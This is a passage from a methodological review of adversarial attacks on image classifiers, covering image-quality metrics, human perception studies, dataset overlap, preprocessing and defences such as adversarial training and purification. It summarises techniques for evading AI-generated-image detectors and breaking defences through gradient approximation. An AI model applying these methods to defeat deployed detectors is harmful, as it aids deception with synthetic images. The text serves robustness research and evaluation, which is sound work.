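FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Identical sets score zero.

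Because FID only compares sets of images, it can miss a complete change of meaning. If an "attack" shuffled the test set so that each image was replaced by a different one, FID would be zero, although most of the images would now show the wrong thing. LPIPS would detect the swap, but it needs an original for every image, so it can't score a digit generated from noise. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) also uses NIQE and BRISQUE, which need no original because they measure how far a single image departs from the statistics of natural images. A natural-looking 8 would score well on both even if the generator had been told to draw a 3.

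The scores can also give conflicting results for the same attack, so a paper that reports only one may have picked the most favourable. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a study of attacks on face recognition, modified an iterative attack to concentrate its changes on the face. LPIPS improved from 0.318 to 0.297, but FID got worse, from 91.5 to 100.0. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), two versions of an attack both had an SSIM of about 0.96 at the same budget, but their LPIPS values were 0.24 and 0.38.

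An evaluation can limit a quality score as well as the pixel changes, and the success rate can depend heavily on that second limit. *FARE* (2026) tests a system that is meant to accept only images from a certified generator. PGD, with every pixel change held to 0.025, got 77.64% of the initially rejected images accepted. With the same attack and pixel cap, also requiring an LPIPS below 0.5 lowered the rate to 58.10%. The rate was 5.53% with an LPIPS limit of 0.1 and 0.67% with the limit of 0.05 that the paper adopted.

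### Asking people

For the AdvGAN paper, Xiao and colleagues paired 100 original photographs with their adversarial versions. Workers saw a pair for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the image that looked more realistic. Fifty workers made 500 choices and chose the adversarial image 49.4% of the time. The margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with guessing.

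The perturbation budget for these photographs was 0.01, or about 2.5/255. That is about a third of the paper's CIFAR-10 budget and a thirtieth of its MNIST budget, so the study can't show that AdvGAN's images look realistic at those larger budgets. Workers were also asked only about realism. They might find two images equally realistic and still notice that they differ, and they weren't asked what the images showed.

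In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) showed eight people 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks, and asked whether each image was original or modified. The last column below gives their answers. The other columns are for examples made on a ResNet-50, with success averaged over nine classifiers, including the ResNet-50.

| Attack | Success | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Judged original |
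|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 23.31 | 0.124 | 49.0 | 57.0% |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 25.86 | 0.323 | 95.8 | 19.2% |
| LTA | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.235 | 96.9 | 19.0% |
| P2FA | 83.4% | 26.92 | 0.232 | 121.1 | 11.5% |

Participants judged the clean images to be original 91.5% of the time. They spotted P2FA's images most easily, although it has the best PSNR of the four attacks, and DiffAttack's were by far the hardest to spot despite a PSNR among the worst. The ranking by FID matches the participants' ranking, but four attacks and eight people are too few to conclude much from that.

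### Trading image quality for success

Shaar and colleagues propose LTA, an attack that alters pictures inside the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and turns the code back into a picture. LTA adjusts the code over 150 steps until the decoded picture misleads a surrogate model. It relies on the existing generator to keep the changes smooth and doesn't train its own.

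Every ten steps, the attack also blurs its changes to the code, and the trade-off between success and image quality is clearest here. Without the blurring, LTA succeeds 98.2% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.381. With it, success falls to 89.9% and LPIPS improves to 0.235. Stronger blurring makes the images cleaner still but lowers success to about 82%. Shaar and colleagues also ran the autoencoder with no attack, and the classifiers got 10.2% of the images wrong. That figure includes both ordinary errors and errors caused by the autoencoder.

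LTA has a nominal budget of 16/255, but it penalises larger changes rather than forbidding them. If no value changed by more than 16/255, the PSNR would be at least 24.05 decibels. LTA's average is 22.26, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255, so at least some of its images exceed the budget. When Shaar and colleagues varied the nominal budget from 4/255 to 32/255, average success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. They suggest that smaller budgets can give comparable transfer, but given the PSNR, it seems more likely that the penalty is too weak to enforce any of these budgets. LTA's lead over P2FA therefore comes partly, and perhaps largely, from making bigger changes.

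GANs can face the same trade-off between attack success and image quality. For the dissertation *Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision*, Areia (2025) first built a GAN that fooled classifiers up to 91.21% of the time but produced poor images. A second design, also trained for image quality, reached 89.63%, with LPIPS values as low as 0.23 and FID values as low as 0.25. LTA has nearly the same LPIPS but an FID almost 400 times as high, so the two FID figures are probably on different scales and shouldn't be compared.

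### What reaches the model

Saving an adversarial image can change it before it reaches the victim model. A generator outputs fractional pixel values, but most image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving rounds each value by up to half a step. This hardly matters with a budget of 16/255. But AdvGAN's cap of 0.01 is 2.55 steps, so a change at the cap has to become either two steps or three, and three exceeds the cap. Rounding can also undo an attack that has only just pushed an image over the decision boundary. The safe procedure is to save the image, reload it, and measure both the change and the attack's success on the reloaded copy.

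JPEG files lose more than this, because the format discards fine detail to save space. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, heavy compression at quality 20 cut the success of PGD at 4/255 from 100% to 19.4%. Compression itself caused some of the remaining errors, since it made the classifier mislabel 10.6% of unaltered images. But this PGD attack was not designed to survive compression. An attack optimised to survive a different cleaning step, one based on a diffusion model, still succeeded 82.2% of the time.

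Deployed classifiers also tend to resize and crop their input. A typical ResNet-50 pipeline scales the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, which discards almost a quarter of the area, along with any adversarial changes there. Li and colleagues found that many earlier evaluations had skipped these steps. When they tested I-FGSM examples made on a ResNet-50 surrogate with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the victim models' average accuracy was 86.16% without the steps and 87.79% with them. If all the errors are due to the attack, its success rate falls from 13.84% to 12.21%, so skipping the steps inflated the rate by more than an eighth.

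An attacker who doesn't know how the victim preprocesses images can't copy those steps. Li and colleagues recommend resizing images to the surrogate's normal input size without cropping them. LTA instead averages its loss over random resizes and crops, so that its changes to the image don't depend on one preprocessing pipeline. When LTA used neither the blurring nor the pixel penalty, the random resizes and crops raised its average success rate from 96.8% to 98.1%. Printing an image and photographing it would alter the pixels much more than any of these steps.

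## How far does the result depend on the dataset?

An attack that works on photographs of birds may fail on photographs of cars. This risk is greater for generator-based attacks than for iterative ones, because the generator learned from one collection of images and may work only on that collection. Papers tend to name a single dataset, such as ImageNet, but one experiment can involve four datasets.

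### Four datasets in one experiment

An evaluation involves four sets of images, one each to train the victim, the surrogate and the generator, and one to test the attack. In many papers all four come from the same collection. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier attacks, and in nearly all of them the surrogate's training data overlapped with the victim's.

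Overlap between the datasets used in an evaluation usually helps the attacker. If the surrogate and victim models were trained on the same images, they tend to learn similar features, so a change that disrupts the surrogate is more likely to disrupt the victim. A generator trained on the same kind of images as the test set is already suited to those images. If it was trained on the test images themselves, some of its success may not carry over to new ones.

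*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) gives an idea of the size of the effect. In every row below, the victim is VGG-19, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and the test images are ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. No pixel value changes by more than 10/255. An attack succeeds if it changes the victim's prediction.

| Surrogate learned from | Generator learned from | Success |
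|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 93.3% |
| ImageNet | paintings | 85.9% |
| chest X-rays | paintings | 47.1% |
| chest X-rays | chest X-rays | 40.8% |
| no surrogate | no generator, only random noise | 23.6% |

Training the generator on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs lowered the success rate by 7 points. Also replacing the surrogate with one trained on X-rays lowered it by another 39. The X-ray surrogate also has a different architecture and task, so the lack of shared data may not explain the whole drop. Random noise under the same cap, the control in the last row, changes almost a quarter of the answers, so the X-ray generator is only 17 points ahead of noise.

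### What the usual benchmarks can show

Four image collections recur in this field.

| Dataset | Usual input | Classes | Difficulty for a GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 digits | easy |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | moderate, since the pictures are small but varied |
| CelebA | aligned faces, often shrunk | 40 yes-or-no attributes, or identities | fairly easy, since faces share a layout |
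| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | hard |

MNIST requires little enough computation for experiments that need many models, such as the 100 victim models of Katzir and Elovici, and people can reliably check its labels. Results on MNIST are weak evidence about photographs, which have colour, texture and backgrounds. CIFAR-10 images have all three, but each contains only 3,072 values. An ImageNet photograph contains about 49 times as many, so an attacker under the same cap per value can make small changes in far more places. Success rates at 8/255 on the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

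CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The eyes and mouths are in roughly the same place in each photograph, which makes the faces easier for a GAN to learn. But a classifier for one attribute, such as smiling, has only one possible wrong answer, so untargeted and targeted attacks on it are the same. Fooling it also doesn't show that the attack would fool a face recognition system, which has to tell thousands of people apart.

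On ImageNet, an attack that adds a small change to an existing picture has an advantage over one that synthesises the whole picture, because its generator doesn't have to produce a convincing photograph. This is one reason synthesis attacks have mostly been tested on digits and faces. ImageNet's labels also make some untargeted successes easy. About 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts as much as mistaking a bus for an ostrich.

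The number of classes can also distort comparisons between victim models. Jalwana and colleagues found that their attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 31 points for two-class models, 38 for 14-class models and 50 for 25-class models, and concluded that two-class models are inherently more robust. Part of this apparent robustness may arise because two-class models have less accuracy to lose before they are reduced to guessing. Guessing between two classes is right half the time, so it would lower the two-class models' accuracy by 42 points, from about 92% to 50%. The 25-class models would lose 78 points, falling from about 82% to 4%.

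### Why so many papers test on 1,000 photographs

ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, but many attack papers use about 1,000, probably mainly because iterative attacks are slow. *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) timed one such attack, NAA, at 1.3 images per second. At that speed, each combination of surrogate model and setting takes 13 minutes on 1,000 images and almost 11 hours on the full validation set. The paper's own generator, once trained, processed 2,218 images per second and would finish the full set in 23 seconds, so the small test set accommodates the slower attacks it is compared with.

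Researchers also choose the 1,000 images in different ways. Wang and colleagues used the "ImageNet-compatible" set from a 2017 contest, which supplies a target label for each image as well as the correct one. Zhu and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from the ImageNet validation set. With 50 validation images per class, such a draw will miss about 360 of the 1,000 classes. Naseer and colleagues used three test sets in one paper: all 50,000 validation images for some comparisons, a subset of 5,000 for others, and the 1,000 contest images to compare with iterative attacks. So "tested on ImageNet" doesn't identify the test images, and small differences between papers' results may come from the choice of images.

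When a generator is tested on a small set of images, readers also need to know what it was trained on. *GE-AdvGAN* describes its dataset as the 1,000 random validation images and names no separate training set, so readers can't rule out that the generator was trained on the same images used to test it.

### Generators trained on paintings, comics and X-rays

Naseer and colleagues tested whether a generator could fool ImageNet classifiers without learning from ImageNet photographs. They trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 pages of comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, and, for comparison, on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images.

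In each training step, the generator alters a painting, and a projection step pulls every pixel back within the permitted change. A frozen classifier, the surrogate, then scores both the original and the altered painting. Since a painting has no correct ImageNet label, the method takes the surrogate's answer for the original as the label y. The generator then trains to increase this loss:

−log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) )

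Here aₖ is the surrogate's score for class k on the original image and a′ₖ is its score on the altered version. An ordinary loss uses only the altered scores, while this "relativistic" loss uses the change in each score, so it measures the effect of the alteration more directly. It raised success rates against four other classifiers from 66–79% to 75–87% when the training images were paintings and the surrogate was a ResNet-152. The paper calls the frozen classifier a discriminator, but the attack is generator-based and not strictly a GAN.

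The abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. The transfer results near 99% come from attacks between VGG-16 and VGG-19, two closely related networks trained on ImageNet. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the paintings generator fooled VGG-19 99.0% of the time but ResNet-152 only 47.9%. Against ResNet-152, the generator trained on ImageNet photographs reached 52.6% and the comics generator 58.2%. The generator's training images mattered less here than the similarity between surrogate and victim.

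The training dataset can matter more against other target models. On the 1,000 contest images, with perturbations of up to 16/255, the generator trained on paintings fooled an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet 64.8% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the one trained on ImageNet and 23.3% for the one trained on comics.

A harder test replaced the ImageNet surrogate with ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, so the attacker had no model trained on ImageNet. With a budget of 10/255, generators trained on X-rays fooled VGG-19 in 41% of cases, ResNet-50 in 22% and DenseNet-121 in 21%. Random noise fooled them in 24%, 18% and 17%. Against the last two, the attack was only slightly better than noise. On ResNet-50, for example, it lowered accuracy to 67.7%, while noise lowered it to 70.7%. The paper's conclusion cites success of about 88% for the X-ray generator, but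 that figure is for VGG-19 at 32/255, where noise alone reached 61%. That budget is twice the largest that ImageNet papers normally use.

Paintings and comics worked better than X-rays even with the X-ray surrogate, reaching 47% and 48% against VGG-19. Naseer and colleagues note that X-rays have little texture, which ImageNet classifiers rely on heavily. The X-ray collection was also the smallest, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its size from that of texture.

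### From ImageNet to other kinds of image

Later work mostly reversed the problem, training the attack on ImageNet and using it against classifiers for other datasets. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, argued that ImageNet is a convenient choice for attackers because it is large, public and comes with many trained models. They also changed the loss so that the generator learns to make the surrogate's middle-layer features for the altered image as different as possible from those for the original. Middle layers respond more to edges and textures than to specific classes, so the attack should also work on models with other labels.

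The table gives the victims' accuracy before and after one version of this attack at 10/255, with two surrogates. Lower accuracy after the attack means a stronger attack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains 96 × 96 pictures in ten classes. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are averages over three victims.

| Victim's images | No attack | VGG-16 surrogate | DenseNet-169 surrogate |
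|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 55.2% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 21.7% | 39.0% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 91.8% | 88.0% |
| Birds | 86.9% | 39.5% | 25.8% |
| Cars | 93.6% | 47.7% | 25.7% |
| Aircraft | 92.1% | 34.7% | 10.7% |

Which surrogate model works better depends on the dataset. DenseNet-169 produces much stronger attacks than VGG-16 on birds, cars and aircraft, but much weaker ones on CIFAR, and neither lowers accuracy much on STL-10 or SVHN. Averaging over the seven datasets hides these differences, giving similar accuracies under attack of 51.5% with VGG-16 and 47.4% with DenseNet-169.

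The bird, car and aircraft datasets may also differ less from the attacker's training data than they seem to. ImageNet contains images of all three, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the victim models for these datasets scale their input values as ImageNet models do, while the victims for the small images don't. Classifiers for such specialised tasks also often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, in which case the surrogate and the victim share training data.

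The threat model assumes the attacker knows only ImageNet, but the evaluation didn't fully follow it. One version of the attack randomly rescales the training images to imitate other datasets, and Zhang and colleagues chose the amount of rescaling by comparing results on the target datasets as well as on ImageNet, which a real attacker couldn't have done. The advantage was probably modest, because raising one of the rescaling settings from its lowest to its highest value lowered accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft by about three points.

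### Removing shared data and labels

Jalwana and colleagues tried to attack models without knowing their training data or list of classes, both of which transfer attacks usually rely on. They collected about two million images from Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on a small part of them, covering two, 14 or 25 classes. They then trained a generator, based on that of Poursaeed and colleagues, to turn random noise into patterns that fool the surrogates. The victims were ordinary ImageNet versions of ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2.

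The table gives the average drop in the victims' accuracy, in percentage points. In the last column the surrogates had learned from ImageNet too, with the same 1,000 classes as the victims. (The paper's text speaks of 25 classes and its results of 24.)

| Surrogates | Collected images, 14 classes | Collected images, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
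| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Without the shared data and classes, the attack loses between 4 and 17 points. That supports the claim that ordinary evaluations overstate transfer, but the attack still removes more than half of the victims' accuracy in several rows. It is much weaker with very simple surrogates. Three two-class surrogates gave a drop of 33.6 points, and a single one gave 20.5.

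The setting is less pure than its name suggests, because the same six classes were used to train and test the generators, so the attacker knew what kinds of picture to expect. The collected images came from searches for ImageNet's class names, and ImageNet's own photographs also came from web searches, so the two collections may look alike. Most surrogates also had an architecture similar to a victim's, as with VGG-16 and VGG-13. These overlaps probably help the attack. However, the ImageNet surrogates had both the victims' data and far more classes, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Jalwana and colleagues also state no perturbation budget for these results, which makes them hard to compare with others.

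### Fakes from sources the attack never saw

Detectors of AI-made images encounter fakes from many image generators, and new generators appear all the time. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* therefore tests its attack, Tricker, on fakes from sources that were not in its training data.

The study uses four detectors and five image sources: BigGAN, VQDM, VAR and two versions of Stable Diffusion. For each source, Tricker was trained on 4,000 fake images and tested on 2,000 others. A separate network was trained for each of the 20 pairs of detector and source.

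Recall after the attack is the share of fakes the detector still labels as fake at a score threshold of 0.5, so lower recall means a stronger attack. The detectors' average recall was 90.4% before any attack and fell to 0.71% when Tricker was trained against the same detector and on the same source as in the test. The study treats these as validation results, so the test fakes may also have been used to decide when to stop training.

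In the cross-source test, the Trickers had not trained on the target source. To attack BigGAN fakes under a detector called D³, the researchers used the four Trickers that had each trained against D³ on one of the other sources, and averaged the results. D³'s recall was 42.58%, compared with an average of 87.6% across all sources without an attack. The attack transferred, but was much less effective than the white-box average. In most other combinations, recall fell much further.

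BigGAN is the only GAN among the five sources, which may be why its fakes were harder to attack using the other four. Leaving out one version of Stable Diffusion is a milder test, because the other version stays in. Some "unseen" sources may therefore be less unfamiliar than others.

Changing the detector mattered more than changing the source. When the source stayed the same but the test used a different detector, average recall was 68.0%. Results also depended heavily on which detector was used for training and which for testing. On unseen sources, a Tricker trained against the detector RINE reduced the recall of another detector, GramNet, to 6.2%, while one trained against GramNet left RINE's recall at 96.4%, about the same as with no attack.

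Even the file format of the test images can determine a result. Recall under transferred Tricker attacks averaged 68.0% without compression and 54.8% after moderate JPEG compression. Compression without any attack gave 55.1%, so the drop is not evidence that the attack became more effective. Much of compression's effect came from GramNet, whose recall on unattacked fakes fell from 93.5% to 0.5% after compression.

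*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) varies the other two datasets. It trains the surrogate detector on one source of fakes and the victim on another, and in almost every case examples made on the surrogate also fooled the victim. But both detectors used the same method to extract image features, so the result covers an attacker who knows how the detector works and lacks only its training data.

### Testing across datasets

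A sound test changes one dataset at a time. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) gives a workable pattern of four cases: attacker and defender share both dataset and model architecture, differ only in architecture, differ only in dataset, or differ in both. Reporting all four shows whether a drop in attack success comes from the data or from the network. To isolate the effect of class labels, Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained separate models on each, so the labels differed while the general kind of photograph stayed the same.

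Held-out data shouldn't inform any decision, including the choice of settings. *NAT* (2025) trains generators on ImageNet and tests them on images of birds, cars and aircraft as well. It used a DenseNet-121 to pick the best 40 of 512 candidate neurons to attack, and notes that earlier feature-based attacks also needed an extra model at least once, to choose a layer. Using an extra model is legitimate if the attacker could have one, but a model that helped to choose the attack shouldn't then count as an unseen victim.

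Papers need to report results separately for each dataset, alongside the victim model's accuracy without an attack. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) separates its results by dataset, and the version of its attack that is generally strongest loses to a simpler one against one of the car classifiers. Papers also need to report the spread across repeated training runs, since it varies by dataset. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their basic attack with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on aircraft, so a two-point lead is more likely to be due to chance on aircraft.

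The amount of training data needs a test of its own. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on 5,794 bird photographs and found that it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 82.6%, whereas their ImageNet generators had reached between 57% and 72%. They concluded that a generator needs a large dataset. But the bird generator also had a narrower range of subjects and a different surrogate. It may have had much less training as well. Their standard recipe goes through the data once, 16 images at a time, which means about 75,000 updates on ImageNet and only 362 on the birds. (Its result on birds is no guide either, because those 5,794 photographs were the bird dataset's test images.)

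A cleaner experiment would draw random subsets of, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images from ImageNet's training set and train generators on each subset against the same surrogate. Every generator would get the same number of updates, and each size would need several runs. If success levels off at 10,000 images, an attacker could collect enough in an afternoon. If it keeps rising up to the full 1.2 million, results from ImageNet-trained generators are much weaker evidence about attackers who have to gather their own data.

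## What does success against a defended model show?

What success against a defended model shows depends on whether the attack took the defence into account. In *Shared Vulnerabilities* by Wang and colleagues, FAP examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained one on only 3 of 500 images. FAP examples made on the defended network itself, with the same perturbation budget of 4/255, fooled it on 150.

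The 3 come from an unaware test, in which the attacker creates adversarial examples against an undefended model and the evaluator then runs them through a defended one. The 150 come from an adaptive evaluation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has specified the whole defence. The attacker may use everything known about the defence, limited only by the threat model, and may adapt again if the defender changes the defence.

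### Four kinds of defence

Adversarial training changes the network's weights and leaves its input alone. With J as the model's error again, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand that attack. Single-step adversarial training uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as the inner attack. Ensemble adversarial training adds single-step examples made on other, fixed networks. Iterative adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes more computation than FGSM.

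Purification puts a cleaning step g in front of the classifier f, so the system outputs f(g(x)) for an input image x. A blur filter or JPEG compression can serve as g. Defense-GAN, a purifier from 2018, searches for a generator input z whose image G(z) is close to x, and classifies G(z) instead. Its generator was trained on clean images, so G(z) should lack the attacker's changes. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the image to mask a small adversarial change, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

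Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guaranteed radius is 0.58. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.4/255 per value, a tenth of the smallest budget common on ImageNet. Larger changes can still succeed, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, gives the "Shadow Attack" as an example of an attack that breaks certified defences.

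Detection defences add a test that rejects suspicious inputs, so the same image has to fool the classifier and pass the test. Athalye and colleagues examined a detector that measures how an input relates to its neighbours in the data. It missed adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even though the attacker had ignored the detector. Success without accounting for the detector is strong evidence against a defence, because a better-informed attacker could do at least as well.

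### AdvGAN against adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues tested defended models against a deliberately weak attacker, one who "is not aware of the defenses". They trained AdvGAN against an ordinary network, then ran its examples through adversarially trained versions of the same architecture. "Semi-white-box" therefore describes the attacker's access to the ordinary network, and the test on the defended networks is a transfer test.

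The table gives a selection of the success rates. "Optimisation" is a slow attack that searches for a small successful change to each image.

| Victim | Adversarial training | FGSM | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | single-step | 4.3% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| MNIST, model A | ensemble | 1.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| MNIST, model A | iterative | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | iterative | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
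| MNIST, model C | single-step | 2.7% | 3.0% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | iterative | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | iterative | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

AdvGAN has the highest success rate in 14 of the paper's 15 comparisons, the exception being model B with iterative training. This lead is consistent, but the comparisons are not independent. An attacker who ignores the defence needs only one generator per architecture, so the 15 results probably come from five generators.

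The lead is also small compared with the share of attacks that the defences stopped. Model A with iterative training withstood 94.4% of AdvGAN's examples and 95.6% of FGSM's. On the Wide ResNet, AdvGAN's success rate fell from 99.3% without a defence to between 13.9% and 20.8% with one. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary classification errors, particularly on CIFAR-10.

The attacks compared with AdvGAN in this test were not hard to beat. FGSM takes a single step. The optimisation attack penalises any change, however small, and Xiao and colleagues set it to stop pushing towards the target class once that class had the highest score. Its examples therefore tend to lie just past the ordinary network's decision boundary, and a differently trained network can easily classify them correctly. AdvGAN penalises changes only above a set length, so its changes may simply be larger within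 the shared cap per pixel. These comparisons also omit PGD, the obvious iterative attack to include.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's examples survive defences better because they look more like real data. Testing this would require removing the discriminator and repeating the comparison on defended models, but they removed it only in a test on an undefended model.

### AT-GAN's much higher rates

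The AT-GAN paper by Wang and colleagues reports success rates of 90% or more against MNIST networks with the same three kinds of adversarial training. In its main tests, the attacker has full access to the defended network. It also reports a transfer test, which uses examples made on a different network, so readers can compare the two kinds of attacker.

| Victim's adversarial training | PGD, made on another network | PGD, made on the victim | AT-GAN, made on another network | AT-GAN, made on the victim |
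|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97.5% | 100.0% | 65.3% | 99.3% |
| single-step | 6.5% | 76.9% | 24.6% | 95.8% |
| ensemble | 4.1% | 96.4% | 27.9% | 96.9% |
| iterative | 4.1% | 9.6% | 17.2% | 90.0% |

In the transfer test, the three defences look about equally good against PGD. With access to the victim, PGD fools the single-step network 76.9% of the time and the ensemble network 96.4% of the time, while the iterative network still resists it. The change of network can't explain the low transfer rates, since PGD examples made on the other network fooled the undefended victim almost every time. Low success rates for attackers unaware of the defence, like those in the AdvGAN paper, are therefore compatible with a very weak defence.

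AT-GAN had a 90.0% success rate against the iteratively trained network, compared with 9.6% for PGD, but the two attacks worked under different constraints. PGD could change each pixel of a real digit by at most 0.3, the kind of change that adversarial training prepares a network for. AT-GAN generates a new digit and has no such cap. The paper is right to conclude that training against small changes does not guarantee robustness to synthesised images, but the results don't show that AT-GAN is better than PGD at the kind of attack the defence was meant to stop.

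Ordinary errors explain almost none of AT-GAN's success, because this victim misclassified only 1.0% of real digits. A bigger concern is that some generated images may not show the digit the generator was asked to draw. In the transfer test, the attack by Song and colleagues, a baseline in the AT-GAN paper, fooled the undefended victim 23.8% of the time and the three defended ones 20.1% to 20.8%. We would expect the defences to make this little difference if about a fifth of the images showed the wrong digit. On MNIST, the AT-GAN paper also ran that attack with zero weight on the part of its objective that keeps the intended digit recognisable. Some of AT-GAN's own transfer successes could have the same cause.

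### How adaptive tests became the standard

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven seemed strong because of what they call obfuscated gradients. The gradient was missing, random or numerically useless, so gradient attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

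PixelDefend, for example, cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. Its creators reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an attack on the whole system, because the gradient vanishes on its way back through the many cleaning steps. Athalye and colleagues got round this by approximating the gradient. A purifier is supposed to return nearly the same image, so g(x) ≈ x, and

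∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f, evaluated at g(x)

The attack runs the image through the real purifier but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Accuracy fell to 9%. For defences that transform the input at random, the attack averages the gradient over several random draws. The paper that introduced one such defence had called a broader attack "computationally impossible", and averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

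Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly. They first showed that some of the GAN's own outputs are adversarial examples. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged and misclassify it. The real version searches imperfectly and often returns a different image, which makes the attack fail, so part of the defence's strength came from a flaw in its search. A second attack, using an approximate gradient, succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

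By 2020 nearly every new defence was tested with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

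Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, including a single-step attack beating an iterative one and a black-box attack beating a white-box one. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases, particularly in defences that inject random noise.

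### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tailored attacks take time and skill, so researchers also wanted a fixed test that anyone could run. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, a third that looks for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack that uses no gradients. Each attack is tried only on the images that the earlier ones failed on, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop was more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

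It is now a routine way to measure how vulnerable models are. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a paper mainly about privacy, runs it on its models with 1,024 validation images at several budgets.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard that scores models by robust accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. An attack can only give an upper bound on this share, since a better attack might succeed where it failed, while a proof gives a lower bound. One small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has both, and its true robust accuracy lies between 32.24% and 32.64%. The trade-off is lower accuracy on unaltered images, of which it classifies only 44.73% correctly.

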